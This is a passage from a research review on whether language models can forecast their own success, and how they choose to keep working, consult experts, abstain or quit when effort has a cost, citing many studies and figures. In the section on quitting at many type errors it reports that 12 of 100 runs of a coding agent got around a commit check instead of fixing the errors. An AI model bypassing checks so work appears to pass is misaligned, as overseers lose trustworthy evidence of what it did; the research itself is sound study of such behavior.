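A coding agent that gives its patch a 70% chance of passing may be using information that only it has, such as an internal signal of uncertainty. Or it may only be judging how hard the bug looks, which another model could do from the same text. To tell the difference, researchers give a second model the same evidence and compare its forecasts of the first model's results with the first model's own. If the second model's forecasts are as accurate, the agent's deserve no special weight. The studies that make this comparison test forecasts of success or behavior, not of the gain from further effort.

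Early results suggested that models have an advantage in predicting themselves. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's forecasts of its own success were slightly higher on questions that only it got right. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models trained to predict the same behavior. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the objection that models are better at predicting similar models, and every model is most similar to itself. The advantage in self-prediction may therefore come from this similarity rather than from inspecting internal states.

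### Predicting right and wrong answers

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two open-weight models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When the models saw only the question, neither had an advantage in predicting its own results. For example, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, while Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

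When the forecasters also saw the answer, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did. Qwen scores higher on the exam (83.5% against 78.3%), so it is more likely to recognize a correct answer, and this helped more than having written the answer.

This test can miss private information when two models succeed on mostly the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. An outside model that knew only which of its own answers were right could therefore predict another model's results on the factual questions with about 80% accuracy.

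One study trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while reading the question) or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own states gave little or no advantage. On questions that only one of the two models got right, they gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. Selecting these questions handicaps the classifier that uses the other model's states, because one model now succeeds exactly when the other fails, so signs of the other model's success lead to wrong predictions. The 5% is therefore evidence that some private information exists, but not an estimate of how much it would improve an ordinary forecast. The models also didn't state any forecasts themselves, so they may be unable to report this information.

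### Predicting behavior from a description, a record or the exact questions

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested self-prediction on nine evaluations of behavior, including giving in to pressure, lying and discriminating. They used nine models from six developers and ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. To test giving in to pressure, they measured, for each exam subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The model then predicted these rates. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, or zero if the model predicts the same rate every time. When predicting from a description, Llama 3.3 scored zero because it predicted that it would never give in.

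Only one of the nine evaluations concerns success, which it measures as the share of questions a model gets right in each MMLU subject. The table gives the correlations for this evaluation separately. The two rows on past results cover eight evaluations.

| Information and forecaster | Average over evaluations | Success by subject |
|---|---|---|
| Description; model predicts itself | 0.04 | 0.06 |
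| Description; model predicts "capable AI agents in general" | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Model's past results; model predicts itself | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Same past results; outside analyst | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Exact questions; model predicts itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Exact questions; model predicts AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Exact questions; average of other models' self-predictions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Average of other models' measured results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

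More information improved the forecasts, but asking the model about itself did not. When given the exact questions, each model gave answers that matched its own behavior (0.27) barely better than other models' behavior (0.25).

The outside analyst was always Claude Sonnet 4, which may simply be better at reading records than some of the smaller models. But the models did no better with their own records than with another model's, which suggests that this skill is not the whole explanation.

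The negative result is less informative for success. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation between exam subjects was specific to one model, because the same subjects are hard for nearly all models, so even perfect self-knowledge could have added little. On tests of whether agents follow company policies, the model-specific share was as high as 97%, yet self-prediction was still poor. This may be partly because a long interaction is hard to predict from its opening.

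A little of the signal may still be private to the model. After the researchers removed what other models' behavior could predict, self-predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the measured rates (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20), though a better reading of the questions could also produce this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides stronger evidence for self-knowledge. In its experiments, a model's explanations of its answers helped other models predict its behavior more than explanations from an unrelated model that had given the same answers. But explaining an answer after giving it is different from forecasting whether it is right.

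The largest frontier models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behavior from a description, although the interval for the difference was wide (−0.12 to +0.17). Training a model on its own record improved its predictions of the behavior it was trained on, but also changed that behavior, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

### A shared sense of difficulty

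In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether the confidence of 20 models on six benchmarks reflected private knowledge. They used two kinds of yes-or-no question. A *prospective* question comes before the attempt, and asks, for example, whether the model can answer without a background paragraph that it has not seen. A *counterfactual* question comes after the model has succeeded with the paragraph, and asks whether it could have succeeded without it. The counterfactual question is close to a question about gain, since it asks whether the extra information made the difference. But it concerns help already received, and a yes-or-no answer can't give the size of the gain.

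On factual questions, the models seemed to rank the questions by difficulty in nearly the same order and to differ mainly in how easy a question had to be before they said yes. Suppose one model says yes to 800 of 1,000 questions and another says yes to 500, almost all of which are among the 800. The models disagree on about 300 questions, and using different cutoffs on the same ranking explains nearly all of that disagreement.

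The shared ranking was only a rough guide to actual difficulty. On SQuAD, a set of questions about encyclopedia articles, the correlation between the models' shared confidence and their shared performance was 0.59 for prospective questions. It fell to 0.23 when the researchers kept only questions on which the models differed substantially in both confidence and success. The same restriction lowered the correlation for counterfactual questions from 0.29 to 0.03.

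If models have private knowledge, then when one predicts that it can solve a problem and another predicts that it can't, the first should be more likely to succeed. Moran and Whiting measured this with Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. It averaged 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems. Even these small values can arise without private knowledge, because a stronger model may both predict success and succeed more often. Among models of similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

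On MATH, the relation came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported the result. Barkan and colleagues avoided this by turning reasoning off. A forecast made after solving the problem can be useful, but by then the model has already done much of the work that the forecast was supposed to help decide on.

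Moran and Whiting also tested whether a typical model on each benchmark could predict its own successes better than an outside forecaster could. They asked the model the same question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as its forecast. They compared this with a consensus forecast, which was the share of all the models that said yes when asked once. A third forecast came from a simple classifier trained on past results. It used surface features, such as length and the number of hedging words, of the question and the reasoning the model wrote before its yes or no. The table gives the AUROC of each forecast.

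| Benchmark and model | Model itself | Consensus of models | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| OmniMath, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |

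The consensus beat the model's own judgment in six of the seven rows. This alone doesn't rule out private knowledge, because averaging many forecasters cancels some of their individual errors. The comparison of pairs is better evidence, although it can miss a private signal too weak to change a yes-or-no answer.

### Acting on confidence without stating it

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, found more support for self-knowledge by testing what models do instead of what they report. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximize its team's correct answers by either answering each hard question or passing it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he could check whether it chose to answer the ones it had got right.

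Many models did so more often than chance, even after he controlled for visible signs of difficulty such as topic, question length and, for some questions, human ratings of difficulty. The effect was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Correctness is an imperfect measure of confidence, so he also measured how widely each model had spread its probabilities over the answer options in the earlier test. The correlation between this spread and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Some models succeeded even when they could output only the decision whether to delegate, and not an answer, which makes it less likely that the option to delegate was merely competing with possible answers.

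Models also often relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more of the factual questions that asked for a number, although they had done better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than either member would have been alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions.

A poor cutoff can waste good information, as it did in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, says that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept too many questions, while Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed on too many.

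These results conflict less with those of Moran and Whiting than they seem to, because Ackerman controlled for features of the question but not for another model's forecast. A question can be hard for language models in general without being long or hard for people, and a second model might recognize this equally well. The Delegate Game therefore shows that models can act on a signal of confidence, but not that the signal is available only to the model itself.

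The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman showed the model a question from the earlier test without its previous answer, told it that the answer had been wrong (which was not always true), and asked for a different one. A model that can predict which answer it would give should avoid that answer. In a neutral version, used for comparison, he told the model that its response had been lost and asked it to choose again.

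Many models changed their answers more often than in the neutral version, but at best about half as much as they should have. Some might have done this without foreseeing anything, by adding randomness or picking an implausible option. Ackerman's checks ruled out these explanations on both sets of multiple-choice questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. If the result extends to coding, an agent that starts again without seeing its failed patch may write much the same patch, even if told to do something different. A forecast that assumes independent attempts would then overestimate how much the second attempt adds.

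### Are the errors specific to the model's own work?

An outside comparison can also show whether a model predicts better outcomes for itself than for others. Blandfort and Pawar found that naming the model in the question made its predictions more favorable than asking about AI agents in general. Naming the model lowered predicted rates of harmful behavior by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the model had only a description, and it raised predictions of success. They added this analysis after seeing the test results.

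Models do not seem to favor their own ideas in the same way. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) found that, after adjusting for each model's general optimism, models' predictions for their own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models' predictions for the same ideas (95% interval −0.06 to +0.08). This agrees with the small test by Kaddour and colleagues, in which self-preference did not explain overconfidence about patches. All the models also underestimated the size of large changes, so their errors about gains were not simply optimistic.

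A model could still be too hopeful about everything. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure such a tendency with 60 short scenarios, such as a student taking an exam. They asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure, and calculated

skew = P(success) − [100 − P(failure)],

with both probabilities in percent. They call a positive skew optimism and a negative one pessimism.

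| Developer | Models tested | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 2 | +5.0 to +16.6 |
| Meta | 1 | +13.1 |
| OpenAI | 3 | +6.3 to +13.1 |
| Mistral | 2 | +9.6 to +12.2 |
| Alibaba | 2 | +9.6 to +11.2 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | +10.3 |
| Google | 2 | +4.2 to +5.1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | −7.7 to +6.1 |

The two negative scores belong to Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7).

The skew, however, is equivalent to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so it measures how far the sum of the model's two probabilities is above or below 100%, not how optimistic the model is. A model that answers 70% for success and 50% for failure gets +20, and so does one that answers 50% and 70%. A model that always answers 95% for success and 5% for failure gets zero, although its answers are extremely optimistic. The skew will be positive if the model overstates whichever outcome the question names.

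In the published averages, GPT-5.4-mini put the chance of success at about 57% and the chance of failure at about 56%, while Sonnet put them at about 43% and 49%. Averaging each model's stated chance of success with the chance implied by its answer about failure gives roughly 50% for GPT-5.4-mini and 47% for Sonnet. The models differ by about 3 points on this measure and by 21 points in skew. The scenarios have no known outcomes, so there is no way to tell which model is more accurate.

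The same correction applies to the paper's claim that post-training determines whether a model is optimistic. Post-training turns a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into an assistant. It lowered the skew in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. Rather than showing that post-training makes a model more or less optimistic, these changes show that it affects how consistently a model answers opposite questions, and does so differently in each family.

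The scenarios are about other people's prospects, so any lesson for forecasts of a model's own work is an inference. One possible lesson is that a forecast gain can be wrong if the two questions used to calculate it are about different outcomes. Suppose the true chance of passing is 40% if the agent submits now and 55% if it continues, and the agent adds 5 points to whichever outcome it is asked about. If both questions are about passing, the agent answers 45% and 60%, and the forecast gain of 15 points is correct. If the question about submitting now is about failing instead, the agent answers 65%, which implies a 35% chance of passing and a gain of 25 points.

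## What models choose when effort has a price

An agent that should submit its patch may keep working for any of three reasons. Its forecast of the gain may be too high. The agent may have a sound forecast but not act on it. Or it may act on a sound forecast but weigh something besides the score and the stated penalty, such as a habit of thoroughness that training rewarded. All three lead to the same unnecessary attempt, so the attempt alone doesn't show which one caused it.

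Earlier experiments suggest that more than one of these reasons applies. In the contract experiment, models made nearly rational decisions given their probability estimates, but those estimates were too high. In the search experiment, agents kept querying a source they had judged useless. Researchers can separate the reasons by giving the model a choice that doesn't depend on a forecast, by supplying the forecast themselves, or by altering the model's confidence and checking whether its choices change.

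### Paying for help at a certain loss

In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A model could answer each question itself or consult an expert, whose answer then replaced its own. A correct answer earned 1 point from either source and a wrong one earned nothing. Consulting cost a fixed fee plus a charge for waiting. If *z* is the model's chance of being right alone, *a* the expert's stated accuracy, *c* the fee and *w* the waiting charge, the model should consult when

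z < a − c − w.

The basic stopping rule applies here too: a model should consult the expert if the expected gain, *a* − *z*, is at least the price, *c* + *w*. A model with a 60% chance of being right should therefore consult an expert who is right 80% of the time if the price is no more than 0.20. The researchers estimated *z* in a separate prompt, from the probabilities the model gave to the four answers, and calibrated it on other questions. They did not ask the models to forecast the gain.

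At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, consulting the expert scored at most −0.5 points even when the expert was correct, while answering alone scored at least zero. Consulting was therefore the worse choice whatever the model's estimates of its own ability and the expert's, so poor forecasts cannot explain why the models still consulted on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

A model that cared only about giving correct answers would also consult the expert when doing so lost points, but it would consult much more often when the expert was more reliable. With no fee or waiting charge, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased consultation by 42 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 percentage points to a rise of 5.6. All seven models consulted more when they were less confident, so their choices depended on *z*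 but hardly on the expert's accuracy or the charges.

The wording of the offer sometimes affected the models' choices more than its value did. When consulting the expert carried no penalty, adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds raised consultation in five models, by up to 23 percentage points. Introducing a waiting penalty of 0.1 points should have lowered consultation in all seven models, but it raised consultation by 12 to 14 percentage points in four of them.

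The researchers turned reasoning off and read each decision from the first token of the reply, so the models could not write out the subtraction before deciding. A model that can reason first might do better. In a broader test of 46 models, including commercial ones, 28 consulted at a guaranteed loss clearly more than 5% of the time.

### Supplying the numbers or applying the rule

To find out where the comparison failed, the researchers removed the questions and gave the seven models only numbers. The models picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. Given both accuracies and the cost, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, while always choosing the same action would have been correct 50% of the time. Given the two expected scores, they chose correctly 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. Their difficulty therefore came mostly from calculating the expected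 scores rather than comparing them.

Supplying the numbers worked much worse when the model also had a question to answer. The researchers tested three small models on 512 science questions, adding each model's calibrated confidence and the expected score from consulting to the prompt. With the original wording, the effect on the average score ranged from a loss of 0.265 points per question to a statistically insignificant gain of 0.026. The added numbers also lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points. Unrelated text of the same length did much less damage, so the extra length was not the main problem.

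All three models scored higher when software applied the rule for them. In a larger test, eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions and could consult Qwen3-32B, which was right 64% of the time. The researchers stored one answer from each model and one from the expert, then compared the model's own choice between them with the rule's choice. Following the rule earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question, averaged over 18 combinations of cost and wording. Both methods used the same stored answers, so the whole gain came from better choices.

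Forecasts for individual questions contributed nothing to that gain. A version of the rule that used only each model's average accuracy did just as well, gaining 0.185 to 0.276 points. In seven of the 18 combinations, the price was so high that the right choice was the same at every level of confidence. Responding to the price would have helped these models more than better estimates of their own chances.

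Fine-tuning also helped, reducing regret (the expected score lost by choosing the worse action) by 59% to 87% on new questions. But the trained models were more likely to make different choices under terms that gave consulting the same expected score. The share of sets of equivalent terms with inconsistent choices rose from 0.05–0.10 to 0.11–0.31. This may be partly because the trained models respond to the terms, while a model that ignores them makes the same choice every time. Two control versions, one trained with a constant waiting charge and the other with mismatched terms, had inconsistency below 0.01, apparently because they rarely changed their choice when the terms changed.

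### Raising and lowering confidence

A model may ask for help more often when its confidence is low, even if confidence does not cause the choice. For example, it might have learned to avoid certain topics. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested for a causal effect by changing a model's internal activity and observing whether it still answered.

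GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, then received the same questions with an option to abstain. It abstained on 56.6% of them. Its confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or wording. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

For the causal test, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity they could change. They recorded this activity on 25 questions where the model strongly favored an answer over abstaining and 25 where it only slightly did. They averaged the activity in each group, then added the difference between the averages to the model's activity on 500 other questions, or subtracted it. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest intervention toward low confidence and 7.0%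 with the strongest intervention toward high confidence.

The intervention changed the choices, but it may not have changed confidence alone. Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to abstaining, so the pattern may partly encode a tendency to abstain. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in how confidence led to a choice. But their measure of the shift includes the probability of abstaining, and Gemma abstained exactly when abstaining was the most probable option, so some of the 67.1% follows from how they defined the measure.

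A model's choice to answer can depend on its confidence and still be a poor choice. Moving from the lowest to the highest confidence raised the share of questions Gemma answered from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on those answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. These figures imply that about 51% of the additional answers were correct, so at the lowest confidence Gemma was withholding answers nearly as accurate as those it gave.

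In the last experiment, the researchers told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained about half the time at a threshold of just 46%. The prompt described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice and mentioned no drawback, which may have encouraged abstention.

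In all four models tested, stated confidence and the confidence calculated from answer probabilities each predicted whether the model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for the other. Correcting only the percentage a model states might therefore leave much of its behavior unchanged. Stated confidence was the poorer guide to whether an answer was right, so a signal can influence a decision without being the most accurate one available.

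All these measurements concern confidence in an answer. Kumaran and colleagues did not ask the models to predict any gain, and they did not state a value for abstaining that could be used to calculate it.

### Spending one budget on several problems

An agent working through a list of tasks has to consider what else it could do with the same tokens. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems with one token budget for the whole exam. The prompt gave each problem's point value and an instruction to maximize the total score. The model could work in any order, skip problems or return to them. The researchers tested five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two versions of DeepSeek-V4.

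They divided each reasoning record by problem and correlated effort and order with each problem's position, difficulty and value. The table shows the average rank correlations.

| | 5 problems | 10 problems | 20 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens spent and difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Tokens spent and point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
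| Order of work and position in the exam | +0.68 | +0.66 | +0.69 |
| Order of work and point value | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

The models mostly worked through the problems in order until the budget ran out. On the 20-problem exams, the open-weight models did substantial work on only 40% of the problems on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on 23%.

Some misallocation could come from poor forecasts, because a model has to predict how many tokens each problem will take. But the prompt states the point values, so even a model that cannot predict which problems are hard should work on a 15-point problem before a 1-point problem. Neglecting those values is therefore a failure to use available information rather than a forecasting error.

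Fan and colleagues also estimated which problems were worth attempting. They let each model try every problem separately with up to 40,960 tokens, then divided the problem's points by the tokens used, counting failed problems as zero. In 10-problem exams with random point values and the easiest problems first, the problems a model worked on had an overlap of 0.59 with the best choices by this measure, the same as expected by chance, and 0.76 with the earliest problems. The models spent 32% of their tokens on problems they had failed in the separate attempts. Each model made only one separate attempt at each problem, so it might have been able to solve some of the ones it failed.

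Working through an exam in order is harmless when the best problems come first. When the easiest problems were worth the most, the two DeepSeek models scored 16 to 19 points lower (out of 100) if the exam began with the hardest ones. Most of the open-weight models lost little or nothing, and some of them departed more from the printed order. On 20-problem exams, all seven models scored lower with a shared budget, by an average of 5 points, than when each problem had a separate prompt and an equal share of the budget. On five-problem exams, they scored 2.6 points higher with the shared budget. Separate prompts also prevent problems from interfering with one another, so the 5-point loss may not be due to allocation alone.

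Telling the open-weight models to plan their budget raised the share of problems they worked on in the longest exams from 40% to 54%, but did not make them favor valuable problems. The original prompt may have contributed to the pattern, because it ended by telling the model to think through each question carefully. The researchers did not ask the models to estimate the gain from working on any problem, so the models may have formed reasonable estimates without using them, or formed none.

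### Long attempts that fail

People often say that reasoning models persist too long on problems they can't solve. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared published records of people and six open-weight reasoning models on the same problems. The main task was a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. The models tended to reason longer on puzzles that took people longer.

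Among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts were about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. The pattern was similar for intuitive questions about physical and social situations. On Cortes, a test of reasoning about relations, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analyzed the groups separately. A joint analysis still found that the relation between length and success differed between people and models, but each model made only five to eight errors on that test.

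Long failures do not show that a model should have stopped earlier. Suppose a model can spend up to ten blocks of reasoning on a problem worth 1 point. Each block deducts 0.05 points and has an independent 10% chance of solving the problem. The model should continue until it succeeds or reaches the limit, because each block adds an expected 0.10 points, more than it deducts. Every failed attempt then lasts ten blocks, while successful ones average 4.6. A model that stops as soon as it succeeds will therefore have longer failures than successes, even if it forecasts perfectly.

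Wang applies the one-step stopping rule to both groups and points out that a person and a model could expect the same improvement in accuracy but value it differently, or face different penalties for continuing. For example, if training rewarded some feature of long responses, a model could continue even when it no longer expected a better answer. The records contain lengths and outcomes but no forecasts, so they don't show whether a model continued for this reason or because its forecast of accuracy was too high.

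They also contain only one run per model and problem. The result for models therefore compares different models on the same puzzle, and does not show whether a single model's failed attempts at a puzzle are longer than its successful ones. Wang proposes assigning token budgets at random to repeated runs and asking for an answer at the end of each. This would measure the actual gain from a larger budget, but getting the model's own prediction of that gain would still require asking for it directly.

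### Avoiding tedious work

A model's choices can also depend on the kind of work. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two versions of a task, one with twice as many items as the other, and then complete the version they chose. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). The researchers measured effort in output tokens and compared the tasks at equal output lengths.

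The models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger for more capable models. The correlation between the difference and a general capability index was 0.83 among nine models that always reasoned before replying. It was 0.58 among nine that did not reason, which was not statistically significant. Output length was the same for both kinds of task, so a simple aversion to writing more tokens cannot explain the difference.

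Neither choice was a mistake, because the prompt gave no points for completing more items. The result shows a tendency that could distort a model's decision about when to stop, but not that it does so when more work earns more points. Expected errors could also have influenced the choices. Unlike the creative tasks, the tedious ones had right and wrong answers, so a model that expected to make an error somewhere in 160 conversions would have a reason to choose 80. The researchers cannot rule this out, because they did not ask the models to forecast their success or the gain from more work.

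### Quitting when there are many errors

A small experiment posted on an online forum is closer to the coding agent's situation. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model that does not reason before acting, had to give a Python package a check to block any commit (saved change) containing type errors, which are mismatches between kinds of data. It then had to fix the existing errors and commit its work. The experimenters varied the number of existing errors and ran each version 100 times.

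| Existing errors | Runs that quit without committing | Of these, runs with no attempt at repair | Median steps before quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 56 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 20 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 17 |

When there were more errors, the agent quit more often and sooner, usually without trying to fix anything. The experimenters interpret this as a reflex triggered by the error count, because the agent never used the count to estimate the work required.

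They then kept the same 258 errors but changed what they told the agent about how its work would be graded. When only a complete repair earned credit, 1 run in 100 began a repair that it verified with the type checker. When credit was proportional to the errors fixed, 41 in 100 did. In each condition, 12 runs got around the check instead of fixing the errors.

An agent that forecast its gain well would also respond to grading this way. Suppose it expects to fix 40 of the 258 errors before it runs out of steps. If only a complete repair counts, its expected gain is zero and it should quit. With proportional credit, the gain is 40/258, or about 0.16, and it should continue unless the effort required outweighs that gain. The experimenters say that fixing all 258 errors would take more than the 100 steps allowed, so quitting could have been the right decision under all-or-nothing grading. However,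 the agent may not have known about the limit, and may simply have taken the mention of partial credit to mean that partial work was welcome.

The experimenters did not ask the agent what it expected to achieve, so its behavior could be either a reflex or a calculation. It would help to ask a copy of the agent, just after it first saw the error count, how many errors it could fix and what score this would earn under each grading rule. If the forecast gain were large and the agent quit anyway, the problem would be how it used the forecast. If the forecast gain were close to zero, making the agent continue could show whether the forecast was right.

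## Methods that correct or replace the model's forecast

If an agent's forecasts are usually too high, its user can correct them using past results. The user can instead rely on a separate program that predicts the outcome from the record of the run. Most of these methods predict the chance of success, and few predict the gain from further effort.

### Recalibrating stated probabilities

Suppose a user has records of 100 patches. The coding agent gave 50 of them a 60% chance of passing, and 10 of those passed. It gave the other 50 a 90% chance, and 25 passed. A logistic correction converts each stated probability *p* into log-odds, z = ln[p / (1 − p)], and replaces *p* with

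p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)).

Fitting this formula to the records gives *a* = 0.77 and *b* = −1.70. The fitted formula changes a forecast of 60% to 20%, one of 90% to 50%, and a new forecast of 80% to 35%.

| | Stated forecasts | Corrected forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast (true rate 0.35) | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Brier score | 0.365 | 0.205 |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The correction fixes the average forecast but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the formula uses only the stated probability and keeps the forecasts in the same order. If the agent gives a sound patch and a broken one the same 60% chance, both become 20%. Most of the improvement in the Brier score also comes from fixing the average, since giving every patch a 35% chance would already score 0.228.

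The same thing happens on real data. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, which answered trivia questions and then judged its answers by the P(True) method of Kadavath and colleagues. A logistic correction fitted to 500 answers lowered the Brier score on 1,784 new ones from 0.314 to 0.189 but left the AUROC at 0.779. Fitting the correction with another 8,000 graded answers made almost no difference. But fine-tuning a copy of the model on those 8,000 answers to act as a checker raised the AUROC to 0.852 and lowered the Brier score after correction to 0.154.

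The researchers then showed an answer only if its estimated probability of being correct exceeded 65% or 85%. Averaged over the two thresholds, they showed answers to 71.0% of the questions when using the uncorrected forecasts, and 35.7% of those answers were wrong. With the corrected forecasts, they showed answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% were wrong. With the trained checker, they showed answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% were wrong. Only two of 2,000 answers passed the 85% threshold with the corrected forecasts. A well-calibrated correction rarely produces a high probability when the underlying signal is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

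On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the correction fitted on the first set still lowered the Brier score from 0.544 to 0.237. But at the higher threshold, where the scoring rule penalized errors more heavily, both the corrected forecasts and the trained checker did worse than refusing every question. Automatic grading had marked some valid answers as errors, but a partial human review did not establish that the checker did better than refusing.

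### Why this need not correct the gain

The error in a forecast gain is the error in the continue value minus the error in the stop-now value, so correcting only one value can make the forecast gain less accurate. In an earlier example, the true values were 0.40 now and 0.55 after further effort, and the model forecast 0.70 and 0.75. A user who has tested many finished patches can learn to lower the 0.70 to 0.40. If the user leaves the 0.75 unchanged, the forecast gain rises from 0.05 to 0.35, while the true gain is 0.15.

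Even when the forecasts for stopping and continuing are both calibrated, the forecast gain can be wrong. Suppose the current patch has a 20% chance of passing on half of the bugs and a 40% chance on the other half, and another attempt always adds 20 percentage points. The agent predicts the stop-now chances exactly, but it can't predict how the two kinds of bug will differ after another attempt, so its continue forecast is always 50%. That forecast is calibrated because the true values, 40% and 60%, average 50%. But the forecast gain is 30 points on the first kind of bug and 10 on the second. If an attempt must add more than 15 points to be worthwhile, the agent will stop too early on the second kind.

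To correct the gain itself, the user needs forecast and realised gains from the same checkpoints, including checkpoints where the agent would have stopped. Collecting them requires forced continuation. The user can then fit a straight line,

corrected gain = a + b × forecast gain.

Estimating *b* precisely takes many checkpoints. On a pass-or-fail task, the difference between two outcomes typically varies around the true gain with a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the forecast gains have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of *b* is about 0.7 / (0.10·√n), where *n* is the number of checkpoints. Reducing it to 0.25 takes about 800 checkpoints. Running several continuations from each checkpoint would reduce the noise but use more compute.

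### Giving a model its record

Some models in the contract experiment became more selective after failing, and prompting coding agents to look for bugs made them less overconfident. Another approach is to summarize a model's past results in the prompt. *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested this as a way for a small model on a phone or laptop to decide which questions to pass to a larger one. Before answering, the model had to predict whether another language model, acting as judge, would grade its answer "great", "ok" or "bad".

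The researchers tested eleven models, with 0.9 billion to 120 billion parameters, on five sets of questions covering medicine, factual trivia, competition mathematics, scientific programming and general exams. Given only the question, the small models typically predicted their grades no better than chance. The researchers then added a report card listing the grade each model had received most often on each set. This raised prediction accuracy by up to 55% on average across the sets, with the largest benefits for small models and those that don't reason before answering. It often didn't help on scientific programming, perhaps because the judge could not grade that work well.

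A report card contains little that would help a model tell one question from another within a subject. Suppose a model gets "great" on 70% of medical questions and "bad" on 80% of programming questions. If it recognizes the subject and copies the grade from the card, its predictions will be right 75% of the time on an equal mix, but it will never predict failure on a medical question it will get wrong. The cards also came from the same five sets the researchers used to test the predictions, so the results don't show how well the cards would work on an unfamiliar kind of task.

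Ashley and colleagues also fine-tuned four models of 0.9 to 8 billion parameters to predict the grades, using the judge's grades for their earlier answers as labels. This improved the predictions by up to 52% on average, and the models no longer had to read a report card with every question. Lin and colleagues improved a small model's cost forecasts by training it, but those forecasts transferred poorly between environments.

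### Giving a model probabilities to calculate with

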